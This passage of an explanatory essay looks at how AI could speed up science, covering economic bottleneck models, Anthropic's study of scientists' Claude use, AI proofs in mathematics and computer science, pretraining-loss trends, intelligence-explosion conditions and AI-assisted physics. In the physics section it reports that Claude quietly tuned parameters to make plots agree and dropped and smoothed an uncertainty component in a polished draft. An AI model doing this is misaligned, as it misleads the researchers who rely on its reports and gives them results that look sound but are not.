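Jones concludes that the range of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does any one of them. He sets a tenfold acceleration as the threshold for "transformative" AI, since growth sped up by a factor of roughly 10 to 20 with the Industrial Revolution. If θ = −1, AI has to take over slightly more than half of the human tasks before a tenfold acceleration is possible. If it takes over 60% of them, machines would also have to become about 100 times as productive to reach that threshold, and at 80% about 10 times. By Jones's reckoning, the "country of geniuses" that Amodei imagined in a datacentre would not bring a tenfold acceleration to a field where computers cannot do at least half of the human tasks.

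Automating more tasks speeds up progress only if AI costs less per unit of work than people do. Suppose machines do half of the tasks and account for a third of the spending. Extending them to all the remaining tasks at their present quality would speed up progress by a factor of 2.25. If they cost as much per unit of work as people, automating every task would not speed up progress at all.

### How strong the bottlenecks are

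In the 90% column of the table, the speed-up ranges from 15 to 3,375 depending on θ, so a forecast of extreme acceleration relies heavily on a number that economists know only roughly. The best estimate comes from an earlier study by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Jones, who analysed hundreds of scientific and technological fields separately and found θ below zero in every one, with a median of about −1. But they estimated θ from differences between the people on research teams. No one has yet measured how well more AI makes up for fewer experiments.

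Jones's other arguments for a low θ are informal but persuasive. Inverting one large regression matrix by hand would take him a lifetime. His computer does it in a minute, but the understanding of economics has not advanced at anything like that rate. Telescopes and microscopes improved enormously on human senses without a matching jump in discovery. He makes the same point about AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. It greatly sped up one important part of drug design, but drug design as a whole has sped up little.

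He also cites Amdahl's law as an example of θ = −1, because a program's overall speed is the harmonic mean of the speeds of its parts. That holds when nobody can move resources between parts. A laboratory can move its budget to wherever work is piling up, which raises the limit in the first column of the table from 1.5 to 2.25 when θ = −1.

All these multiples describe the initial jump. Jones cites evidence that ideas get harder to find, both in the economy as a whole and in chip-making, so the growth rate would later fall from its peak. The same averaging happens across the economy, where slowly improving industries, the weak links, hold down total growth.

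### What scientists use Claude for

Jones is also a lead author, with Johannes Hermle and Lukas Althoff, of Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), which applies this approach to researchers' actual use of AI. Anthropic sells Claude, and every figure below depends on its data or on the authors' modelling choices.

PyTorchKR's *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), a detailed summary in Korean, describes how Hermle and colleagues analysed 207,049 research sessions by people on individual subscriptions between 2 August and 30 September 2026. Of these, 128,914 were in Claude's general chat and office tools and 78,135 were in Claude Code, which is mainly for programming. To protect users' privacy, a language model read each session and recorded only labels. It first classified the session as scientific research or not, then assigned it a field, a subfield and a task.

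The labels came from SciNet, a public catalogue of scientific work (Althoff 2026). It covers 34 fields, 318 subfields and 7,262 tasks, with estimates of how many hours a year researchers spend on each task. Althoff and Cristian Alamos built it with a language model, following the pattern of the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, and checked it against thousands of papers and a collection of laboratory protocols.

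Hermle and colleagues tested the labelling on 5,000 invented transcripts with known labels. The model got the field right 83% of the time, the subfield 74% and the task 69%. The wording revealed the label in half of the transcripts, and the task score fell to 64% when these were excluded. The errors matter less for broad patterns. The main correlations changed by no more than 0.04 when the researchers kept only the sessions that the model had labelled with high confidence.

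Computer scientists accounted for the most Claude sessions (11.9%), followed by engineers (8.4%) and medical researchers (7.7%). Medical researchers rank third because there are many of them, though they and chemists used Claude less than their numbers would predict. Computer scientists make up 4.3% of the world's researchers but accounted for 32.7% of Claude Code sessions. Specialists in AI and machine learning make up 1.2% of researchers and accounted for 15.2% of those sessions.

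The study also compared what people used Claude for with how researchers spend their time. Most of the figures in this table come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026), and those for writing come from PyTorchKR.

| Activity | Share of research time | Share of Claude sessions | Share of Claude Code sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering data | 28.6% | 11.5% | 11.9% |
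| Analysing data | 27.6% | 33.7% | 48.1% |
| Writing and communication | 16.0% | 32.0% | 17.6% |
| Ideas and hypotheses | 7.1% | 4.2% | 2.1% |

Hermle and colleagues also surveyed 528 scientists, most of them active AI users in the life and health sciences. The scientists ranked ideas and hypotheses as most important for research results and data gathering second. These were the two activities for which people used Claude least relative to the time they take. Hermle and colleagues suggest that this is because gathering data often means physical work, researchers may develop ideas during sessions that the model labelled as something else, and some scientists prefer to think of ideas themselves or find AI weak at it. In a separate sample from Claude Science, a product for researchers that Anthropic launched in June, ideas and hypotheses made up 8% of sessions, close to their share of research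 time.

The research time in the table excludes teaching, reviewing and other duties, which SciNet estimates take up 63.4% of researchers' working hours. AI could also add to research by shortening those duties, but the comparison does not include this effect.

### How the study scored ability

Hermle and colleagues estimated how much of each task AI could do by having a language model compare tasks in pairs and judge which of the two AI could do better. They turned these judgments into a ranking, much as chess ratings are calculated from wins and losses. Plotting data and running statistical tests ranked near the top, and purifying mixtures in a laboratory ranked near the bottom, according to the Chinese news account *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告：全球科研产出或拉爆16倍* (新智元 [Xinzhiyuan], 2026).

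Actual use matched the ranking. Tasks in the top fifth made up twice as large a share of Claude sessions as of research time, and four times as large a share of Claude Code sessions. People hardly used either for tasks in the bottom fifth.

The score was highest for tasks that suit reinforcement learning, where a computer can simulate the work, check the answer and give quick feedback. The correlation was 0.78, compared with 0.69 for purely mental work and −0.57 for physical work. This fits the argument that mathematics was easy for AI because its answers are easy to check. But the support is weaker than it looks, because language models helped to make both sets of scores. If language models tend to rate AI as good at whatever a computer can check, that tendency alone would produce some of the correlation.

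### The scenarios

Hermle and colleagues then asked how much more research a fixed budget would buy. They assumed that the survey's five levels of AI involvement, from none to full automation, would replace 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of human hours, and used the ability scores to assign a level to each task. They estimated that present AI could take over 27% to 52% of research hours, depending on the field, with a median of 38%.

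One calculation assumes that an hour of a researcher's time costs $95, an hour of an AI agent's time costs $30, and the agent needs a fifth of an hour to save a person one hour. The agent then does $95 of human work for $6, about one-sixteenth of the cost.

In one scenario, AI has its present abilities and all researchers use it wherever it can help. In a second, AI does 75% of the non-physical work, and in a third it does all of it.

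| Field | Present abilities | 75% of non-physical work | All non-physical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics | 2.02 | about 7 | 15–16 |
| Computer science | 1.96 | nearly 8 | 15–16 |
| Chemistry | 1.41 | 2–3 | 3–4 |

The present-ability figures are close to what the fixed-proportions formula gives. With *b* = 16, the formula gives 1.95 for *s* = 0.52 and 1.34 for *s* = 0.27, close to the 1.35 that Xinzhiyuan gives for the arts. For exactly 75%, the formulas would give between 3 and 5 in a field with no physical work. The figures for the 75% scenario are higher, so that scenario probably lets AI do more than 75% of many tasks.

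When AI does all the non-physical work, research speeds up 15 to 16 times in mathematics, statistics, computer science, economics, psychology and the arts. The arts need little physical work, but their gain at present is small because they depend on interpretation, which a computer cannot easily score. Biology, chemistry and materials science stay at 3 to 4 times, because about 40% of the research hours in those fields are physical. Jones's formula gives a speed-up of 3.3 times if θ = −1, physical work takes 40% of hours and AI costs one-sixteenth as much as people.

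Physicists would be spread across this range, because theorists work much as mathematicians do, while experimental groups have to build and run equipment. By the same formula, a group that spent 20% of its hours on physical work would speed up about 6-fold. Even 4% would lower the speed-up from 16-fold to under 13-fold.

These are scenarios, not forecasts. Hermle and colleagues attach no dates or probabilities to them and say that the figures follow from assumptions. The top figure, 16, is $95 divided by $6, so halving the price of AI would raise it to 32 without any change in what AI could do. In chemistry, the same price cut would raise the figure only from 3.3 to 3.9, and free AI would raise it only to 6.25. Robots that did half of the physical work as cheaply as AI does the non-physical work would raise it almost as much as free AI would.

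According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026), about 40% of the scientists surveyed expected AI to carry out whole research projects on its own by 2030, and about 64% expected it by 2035, while 16% thought it would never happen. Most of them were already keen AI users, so scientists in general may be more cautious.

### How well the assumptions hold

The ability scores are the least certain input. Comparing tasks in pairs shows which are easier for AI, but not how many hours it saves. Hermle and colleagues estimated the hours by matching the ranking to a five-step scale, and the match could be wrong for all the tasks at once. Claude usage only partly confirms the scores, because people also use AI for work that they then have to redo. Such errors make a modest difference in the present-ability scenario, where the gain is between 1.3 and 2 whether the right share is 27% or 52%. The scenarios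 near full automation are much more sensitive. If AI could do everything in a field except come up with ideas and hypotheses, which take 7% of research time, Jones's formula with θ = −1 gives a gain of about 11 instead of 16.

Anthropic also chose the data. The sessions come only from people with individual Claude subscriptions and exclude programs that call Claude automatically, which may include some of the most automated research. In *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that the analyses AI companies publish "often answer the lab's questions" and not those of outside researchers. Scientists' use of OpenAI's ChatGPT also seems to be concentrated in a few activities. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) found that reading and writing accounted for more than half of their messages.

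The scenarios also assume full adoption, but the study's own data show that researchers in the humanities, and in social sciences other than economics, made little use of Claude Code. If a fifth of a field's researchers doubled their output and the rest produced the same amount as before, the field would produce 20% more. Adoption will probably keep rising, but the scenarios do not specify a rate. A larger study, which Anthropic began in early 2026 with a survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists, may provide better evidence on the effects of adoption. It includes a randomised experiment that gives researchers access to Claude Code.

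The cost of equipment and materials may matter more than any of this. Radar Digital notes that the simulations do not fully account for it. In Jones's own paper, non-salary costs are about a third of research spending. If AI left those costs unchanged and did all the human work at a sixteenth of the cost, the same formula with θ = −1 would give a speed-up of 4 instead of 16. For a laboratory science in which people still did 40% of the hours by hand, it would give about 2 instead of 3.3. Mathematicians need little equipment, so this correction hardly affects them and widens the gap between mathematics and laboratory science.

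Radar Digital adds that the simulations also do not fully account for the quality of hypotheses. If a field has already tested its best ideas, it could test twice as many ideas and learn less than twice as much.

The scenarios also assume a fixed list of research tasks, which AI is likely to change. *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (2026) argues that the important effect of language models on a team is the change in who does which task. A biologist who can analyse data with AI no longer has to wait for a statistician, and the two no longer spend time explaining things to each other. Such changes could make the true gain larger than the scenarios suggest. New tools can also create new human tasks. The economist Bronwyn Hall noted in a response to Jones that computers sped up key parts of particle physics enormously while people went on doing a large share of the important work.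 *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a Google study, found a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and heavy demand for checking AI output.

Mathematics shows how the fixed list can mislead. In the scenarios, the field can gain at most 16-fold, but by djbinder's count the number of much-discussed problems solved per year has risen more than 60-fold. Part of the difference arises because the count covers only one kind of result and because AI cleared a backlog. But the scenarios also assume that AI does the same work as a human researcher at a lower cost. In October, OpenAI's model proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and savings on wages don't measure the value of those proofs. If AI did the same in another field, the 16-fold ceiling would be too low there too.

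The last assumption is that researchers will need the same physical work as now. They might need less if AI could find answers in existing data. The *Scientific Challenge Atlas*, from the Michigan Institute for Computational Discovery and Engineering, is a public list of open scientific problems that might be solved by reasoning and computing alone. It divides problems into three kinds. Some need only reasoning, because existing data and theory already contain the answer. Others need a large search using a model of the world that scientists trust, such as a search for a material with given properties. The rest need new measurements, because the existing data fit more than one answer.

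AI could remove nearly all of the work on a biology problem that needs no new measurements, and the gain could be far above 3 or 4. The gain could be close to none if the problem needs a five-year study of patients. Michigan's researchers hypothesize that a meaningful fraction of important open problems need no new measurements, and they set up the list to investigate this. The average gain for biology depends on how many of its problems are of each kind.

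## Computer science and AI research

Computer science shares most of the features that made mathematics easy for AI, since theorists prove theorems and engineers can test programs by running them. The field also includes AI research, where a speed-up could spread to every other science by producing better AI.

### VP ≠ VNP

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof that two classes of formulas, VP and VNP, are different. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant had conjectured this in 1979.

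Two formulas, the determinant and the permanent, illustrate the conjecture. Both start from a square table of numbers and use every product that can be made by multiplying one number from each row, with no two from the same column. The determinant adds some of these products and subtracts the others according to a fixed rule, while the permanent adds them all. *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)* (Gil, 2026) works through the table with rows 1 2 3, 4 5 6 and 7 8 9, which has a determinant of 0 and a permanent of 450.

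The determinant and the permanent of a table with 50 rows and 50 columns each combine more than 10^64 products. The determinant subtracts some of these products, which allows a shortcut that takes only around 100,000 arithmetic steps. The permanent adds them all, and the best known method for computing it takes more than 10^15 steps, with the work roughly doubling for each added row.

VP contains, roughly, the formulas that a small circuit of additions and multiplications can compute, where "small" means that the circuit grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. VNP also contains formulas that add up a huge number of cases, such as the permanent. To prove that the two classes differ, someone had to show that no small circuit computes the permanent. 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026) reports that nobody in more than forty years had shown that the permanent of an *m*-by-*m*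 table needs more than about *m*² log *m* steps, which is hardly more than it takes to read the table. The new proofs show that the number of steps eventually exceeds every fixed power of *m*.

People did very little of this work. *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an internal Claude model found Anthropic's proof, wrote the 70-page paper and produced about 73,000 lines of Lean, while Anthropic's researchers helped improve the presentation. OpenAI released its proof, with about 440,000 lines of Lean, less than four hours later. The two proofs share some ideas but differ at key steps, according to *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026). For the Riemann hypothesis, by contrast, Alpöge chose where Claude should look.

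Neither proof settles the more famous question of P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (2026) explains that a circuit in VP must give the right answer for any input numbers, while an ordinary computer can manipulate strings of 0s and 1s in any way, which leaves more room for shortcuts. Nobody has ruled out a method that computes permanents quickly by manipulating individual bits, and such a method would mean that P equals NP. Tom Gur of the University of Cambridge thought the proofs went far beyond previous techniques, but Varun Kanade of the University of Oxford said that P versus NP would still need new methods.

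### The spanning-tree algorithm

On the same day, three computer scientists posted an algorithm for finding minimum spanning trees. If a company wants to join a set of towns by cable and knows the cost of every possible link, the minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of links that connects all the towns.

A simple method sorts the links by cost and adds them one at a time, cheapest first, skipping any link between towns that are already connected. It always finds the right answer, but for a billion links the sorting takes about 30 comparisons per link. In a linear-time algorithm, the work per link stays the same however large the network gets. No algorithm can do fundamentally better, because every algorithm has to look at each link at least once.

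*Linear-Time Pointer-Machine Algorithms for Path-Evaluation Problems on Trees and Graphs* recounts how close researchers had come to this limit by the early 2000s. Karger, Klein and Tarjan had a linear-time algorithm that relied on random choices, and Fredman and Willard had one that did more with the costs than compare them. Chazelle's algorithm used only comparisons and no randomness, but took slightly more than linear time. Pettie and Ramachandran proved that their algorithm was as fast as any of that kind, up to a constant factor, but could not say how fast it was. It remained open whether a linear-time algorithm could use only comparisons and no randomness.

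In a statement that Aaronson quoted on his blog, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song wrote that GPT-6.2 Astra had generated the main ideas in their paper *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026) "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They had verified, simplified and clarified the result. The result also implies that Pettie and Ramachandran's earlier algorithm runs in linear time.

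The practical gain is probably small. The extra factor in Chazelle's running time grows so slowly that it is at most about 4 for any network a computer could store, and the way a program is written can easily affect its speed by more than that.

In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) mention another AI result in the same field, a Lean proof of a conjecture about quantum speed-ups. Theoretical computer science has clearly sped up along with mathematics. But its researchers do the same kind of work as mathematicians and use the same proof checker, so this speed-up is weak evidence about fields that don't rely on proofs.

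### Rewriting large programs

Software engineers write few proofs, but they can test much of their work automatically. In 2026, some of them used AI to translate very large programs from one programming language to another. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how one engineer supervising Claude translated Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, from about 535,000 lines of Zig into Rust in 11 days.

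GitHub rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot coding agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that this took about three and a half months and that one engineer, backed by a team, led most of the work. The engineer put the AI bill at about $120,000, or 15 cents a line, and estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year or two. By that estimate, GitHub finished three to seven times as fast and cut labour by an even larger factor.

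AI is unusually well suited to rewriting existing programs. The old program already determines what the new one should do, so engineers can run both on the same inputs and compare the results thousands of times without anyone reading the code. Tests provide weaker assurance than a Lean proof, though, because they cover only the cases that someone tried. A program can pass them all and still fail on an unusual input, run slowly or be hard to maintain. Unlike a rewrite, a new product also requires someone to decide what it should do.

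A test can also measure something other than what people want to measure. Rybin (2026), in *GPT 6.2 Astra is superhuman in mathematical optimization*, gave Astra open problems like those companies solve to plan schedules or pack containers. A computer can check proposed solutions to these problems. One Astra agent outperformed all human-designed software, working for about half an hour per problem. It fully solved ten open problems of one type. In a few cases across the whole test, the best solution was already in the literature.

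Rybin then gave Astra a small image-recognition network and asked it to minimise the network's error on a set of training images. Astra's version of the network recognised every training image but only 70% of new images, compared with 85% for the baseline. Astra did what Rybin asked, since the prompt had presented the task as pure optimisation. But people build such networks to recognise new images, which a low training error did not guarantee.

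### What pretraining loss measures

In AI research, a computer can calculate a model's pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first three words and gives a probability to every possible next word. If it gives "chocolate" a probability of 0.5, the loss for that word is the negative natural logarithm of 0.5, which is 0.69. At a probability of 0.25, the loss is 1.39. Averaging over a long text gives the model's loss, also known as log-perplexity. (In practice the units are tokens, which are words or parts of words.)

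Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness abilities that come from a single process, learning to predict. On 22 November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the loss of 13 OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to the present, on code from the company's own codebase. He wanted AI companies to use the measure to agree on limits to the pace of development. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, he also thinks that advances in training methods could come in a burst as early as 2027, much as advances in mathematics have, with AI contributing to the discoveries.

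In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, calculated that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and then by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. The typical probability that a model gave to the correct next token used to rise by about 2% a year and now rises by about 17%. Standard scaling laws, which describe how loss falls as companies use more computing power, would have suggested a slowdown.

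### Why loss fell faster

AI assistance could explain the change, but so could ordinary human work that took a long time to produce results. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later stages of training. That made the earlier trend unusually flat, so the factor of seven is larger than it would be against a more typical trend.

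gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on LessWrong, gives a rival account. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Around March 2026 it finished a model, nicknamed Spud, that its president Greg Brockman described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Under this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining, applied the ideas that its researchers had accumulated, and then used computing power that it could have used earlier. gw doesn't claim that this is definitely true, but considers it the explanation that others have to beat.

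The timing gives gw's account some support. The trend bends in February 2026, and people must have planned the models behind the bend months earlier, with the weaker AI tools of 2025. If a backlog caused the bend, loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used the backlog up. If AI assistance caused it, the faster fall should continue and probably steepen as the assistants improve. Raschka would like to see the same chart with computing power on the horizontal axis, which would show how much of the fall came from larger training runs.

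The measurements may also be unreliable, because OpenAI's models split text into tokens differently from GPT-4o onwards and the published figures may not correct for that. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve was an artefact. Don't Worry About the Vase describes this as unlikely but possible, since OpenAI tested the models on a small amount of text.

Loss also omits much of what makes models useful. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) published Anthropic's falling loss curve and noted that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. In Lorica's comparison, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a measure of ability and o3 scored 149, largely because of reinforcement learning. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* found that, among downloadable models with equal loss, ability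 still rose 52% as fast as it did at the frontier of downloadable models. Loss therefore missed about half of the progress, although Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading companies' models.

### Measurements inside the labs

A July report from METR (2026) collected the available estimates of how much faster researchers work with AI. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, gave a self-reported productivity gain of around fourfold, and a METR survey gave around twofold. Anthropic's engineers also added eight times as many lines of code to its programs. METR urged caution about all of these figures, since people estimate their own productivity badly and lines of code are hard to convert into research progress. Only four of 18 people in Anthropic's survey thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on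 the tools around it.

The same companies' models have also improved faster, but here too the cause is uncertain. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of ability and attributed it to reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. On one of those measures, an index that combines many tests, OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's models did so in late 2025. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist asks why anyone should attribute the second speed-up to AI doing research when the first happened without it. Anthropic may simply have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later.

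dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, re-plotted METR's data on Anthropic models, some of which appear to be unreleased. The data fit a jump when the larger Mythos models arrived, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. dprkay suspects that using Mythos inside Anthropic caused some of that increase. If the fourfold productivity estimate is also right, Anthropic's researchers became much more productive than its models' progress would suggest, which is what one would expect if another step were holding the research back. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reached a similar view. AI had made AI researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to accelerate progress much.

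In one newer approach to measuring this, researchers at Anthropic divided the company's model development into 378 task categories, weighted each by staff time and rated how far AI had automated it. They published only totals, so outsiders cannot yet use the data to estimate how fast the automated share is growing.

### When AI progress would keep accelerating

Transfer through AI research depends on a feedback loop. AI systems do some of the research, which leads to better training methods and models. The new models can do a larger share of the research, or the same work with less computing power. The same chips can then support more research, which leads to further improvements.

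Diminishing returns work against this loop, because researchers can find each idea only once. For example, they have already removed duplicated text from training data and found a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Whether the loop accelerates or fades depends on which effect is stronger.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, works out the condition for lasting acceleration when the number of chips and the number of human researchers stay fixed. Tadepalli, who works at the research organisation GovAI, uses the term "effective compute" for the amount of research work that the available chips can do, measured in equivalent human researchers. Each doubling of all the research effort so far must more than double effective compute. Writing *r* for the number of doublings of effective compute per doubling of research effort,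 the condition is *r* > 1. Past growth rates give an estimate:

*r* = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research effort = 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

Each year, a given amount of computing power did about 2.5 times as much work as the year before, while research staff grew about 2.4-fold. (0.92 and 0.86 are the natural logarithms of the unrounded factors.) In Tadepalli's simulations, the 95% range for *r* was 0.45 to 2.52. Under the same equations, if efficiency is the limit on progress, each doubling of research effort takes 2^(1 − *r*) times as long as the one before.

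| *r* | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for the tenth doubling, if the first takes a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 46% longer | 31 years |
| 1 | The same | 1 year |
| 1.07 | 5% shorter | 8 months |
| 2.52 | 65% shorter | 40 minutes |

The last row is not a literal forecast. Genewein and colleagues note that growth of this kind in real systems usually hits a limit and flattens into an S-shaped curve. But the table shows how sensitive the outcome is to *r*, and the central estimate implies only a gentle acceleration.

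Research tasks that only people can do limit total output, as in Jones's model. Acceleration therefore also requires AI to take over the remaining human tasks fast enough to keep raising that limit. Efficiency gains alone would leave human tasks as the bottleneck, and taking over more tasks without becoming more efficient would spread the same computing power more thinly.

Tadepalli measured the second condition using METR's tests of the longest tasks that AI completes half of the time, where a task's length is the time skilled people need to do it. That length has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth to better software and the rest to more computing power. Under his assumption about how research work divides into short and long tasks, each doubling automates about 60% of the work that people still do. This gives a figure of 3.45, well above the threshold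 of 1.

In 200,000 simulations that varied the inputs within the published evidence, both conditions held in 49%. Tadepalli says the 49% is not a probability of an explosion in AI progress, because the data are too weak to support one. Efficiency was the tighter condition in 80% of the simulations, which he considers a firmer result.

The estimate of efficiency is also the most disputed. Tadepalli combined four sources, three of which imply values of *r* between 1.07 and 1.36 if used alone. The fourth counts only improvements that help equally at every scale of training and implies an *r* of about 0.1.

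Davidson's (2026) *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* addresses the reason for this gap. Some methods help large models much more than small ones, so when a company discovers such a method and then trains with far more computing power, the method's measured benefit grows. That growth would be missing during an explosion with a fixed number of chips, so past data make *r* look too high. Davidson thinks the bias is small, because companies probably compare successive models every few months, when computing power has grown only a little. Even so, Tadepalli's central estimate is only 7% above the threshold of 1, so a fairly small correction would push it below.

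### Computing power for experiments

Tadepalli's model covers the chips that run AI researchers but leaves out the chips that run their experiments. Researchers usually have to train a model with a new training method to find out whether it works. Loss is easy to calculate, but the training run makes AI research take more computation to check than mathematics. If a company has a thousand times as many AI researchers and no more chips, most of the researchers may have to wait to run their experiments.

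How much this matters depends on how easily more thinking can make up for fewer experiments. Suppose output depends equally on researchers and experiments, and AI multiplies the number of researchers by 100 while the experiments stay the same. If the two must go together in fixed proportions, output does not rise at all. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, it doubles. With an elasticity of 2, it rises about 30-fold. According to Tadepalli, existing estimates range from fixed proportions to easy substitution, which covers all three cases. He cites a 2025 paper by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?*

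People who expect a severe bottleneck can point to evidence that progress has come mostly from better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with combinations of the methods and data that were public in each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the computing power needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 12.0, compared with 3.7 for better model designs and training methods. It is hard to tell whether a new way of filtering data helps without training models on the result, so thinking alone may not produce many more such gains. However, these tests were small-scale, and the leading companies may get their gains differently.

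Better AI researchers could, however, choose their experiments more carefully, learn more from each one and test more ideas on small models. Efficiency gains also reduce the computing each experiment needs, so a fixed number of chips can run more experiments every year. But methods that help only large models would still have to be tested on large models. The best evidence would come from a company that gave AI researchers a fixed number of chips and measured how much faster they improved its models, but no company has published such a test.

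In practice, the number of chips is still growing. Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly trends: 1.5-fold from better hardware, 2.5-fold from more spending and 3-fold from more efficient algorithms. Together they raise effective computing power about 11-fold a year. If the hardware and spending trends stopped, growth would fall to 3-fold a year, and some of that probably depends on researchers having more chips each year for experiments.

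Other sciences could gain from AI research even without an explosion. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the cost of running a given AI task falls at least fourfold a year, so a task costing $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. This would raise the 15- to 16-fold ceiling in Anthropic's scenarios for fields without physical work.

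## Physics

Theoretical physicists work out what a set of laws implies, mostly with mathematics and computers. Experimental physicists test whether nature behaves that way, often with instruments that take decades to build. In 2026 AI solved hard problems in theoretical physics, but it had much less effect on building detectors and collecting data.

### Where theory stops resembling mathematics

When an electron and its antiparticle collide at high speed, they produce a spray of particles, and physicists describe its shape with a number called the C-parameter. Experimenters have measured precisely how often each value occurs. Quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force that holds atomic nuclei together, should predict those frequencies, but the calculation is so hard that physicists have to approximate. At one value, where the distribution has a kink known as the Sudakov shoulder, the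 standard approximations give nonsensical results.

The measurement needed a particle collider and so is unlike anything in mathematics, though the algebra within an approximation is very similar to mathematics. Choosing the approximation falls somewhere between the two, because no proof checker can certify that everything a physicist left out was safe to ignore. A theorist can make every step correctly and still get the physics wrong if the approximation omits something that matters.

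*Vibe physics* describes how Matthew Schwartz, a theoretical physicist at Harvard, used this problem in December 2025 to test whether Claude Opus 4.5 could do a project suited to a second-year graduate student. He gave Claude only written instructions and edited no files himself. He chose a calculation he was confident he could do, so that he could judge the answers.

Three AI models drew up a plan of 102 tasks. Claude finished a first pass in about two and a half hours, and by the end of the third day it had a professional-looking 20-page draft. Schwartz read it closely and found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make its plots agree. In one uncertainty chart, it had dropped a component it considered too large and then smoothed the curve. The paper's central formula was also wrong because Claude had copied it from a different physical system. Schwartz took hours to find that error,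 though Claude could correct it after a brief instruction. He also had GPT and Gemini check the calculations, but in a few places all three models missed the same terms.

The corrected paper took two weeks. Schwartz estimates that it would have taken him three to five months alone, or one to two years with a student, and describes the gain as tenfold. His estimate for working alone implies a speed-up of 6.5 to 11 times. Under the fixed-proportions formula, a speed-up that large means AI took over at least 85% of the work. But the speed-up is based on one expert's guess about a project he had picked to suit the model. Anthropic published the essay and later paid Schwartz as a contractor on another project.

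Schwartz soon had four or five projects running at once, but he did not publish a paper every two weeks. He used the time to attempt harder problems, and most of those attempts failed. Counting his papers would therefore miss much of what AI had changed.

### Scattering and black holes

Schwartz also mentions a paper on particle scattering that his Harvard colleague Andrew Strominger and others worked on with OpenAI. Physicists describe scattering with amplitudes, which give the probability of each possible outcome of a collision. As Schwartz understood it, an unreleased version of GPT did one difficult technical calculation largely by itself.

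Theorists usually calculate the amplitude for a particle collision as a series of corrections. Each correction adds a "loop", which stands for particles that appear and vanish during the collision, and every extra loop makes the calculation much harder. In *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops*, von Hippel (2026), a former theoretical physicist who now writes about science, recounts challenging AI companies to make progress on a problem of this kind. He wanted a task that people knew how to do in principle but that looked too large to carry out. Claude computed a nine-loop amplitude within about a month. The calculation is in N=4 super-Yang–Mills theory, a highly symmetrical relative of the theory of the nuclear force that physicists use to develop their methods. The theory does not describe real particles, so no experiment could check the answer.

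In November, Anthropic's *Claude solves two open problems in the physics of black holes* (2026) reported two results by Claude Fable 5.2, the company's latest public model. One concerns the Hawking–Page transition, in which hot radiation in a certain kind of curved space gives way to a black hole. The other concerns the modular bootstrap, a method that uses mathematical consistency to limit which quantum theories are possible. Both bear on the search for a quantum theory of gravity, where experiments can provide very little evidence.

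All these cases involved working out the consequences of a theory physicists had already settled on, which is the part of physics closest to mathematics. Nobody has yet reported an AI system proposing a new law of nature that an experiment then confirmed.

### BootLoops

After the first experiment, Schwartz stopped giving Claude the kind of project he would give a student and looked for problems that suited it. *Claude-shaped science* (Schwartz, 2026) describes how this led to BootLoops, a free toolkit for exact calculations. Claude plans a calculation and runs the programs, and the programs compute every number, which removes the main danger of the earlier project. When a problem needs a tool that does not exist, Claude writes one, tests it on cases with known answers and adds it to the kit. All the improvement therefore accumulates in the software, since the model itself does not change.

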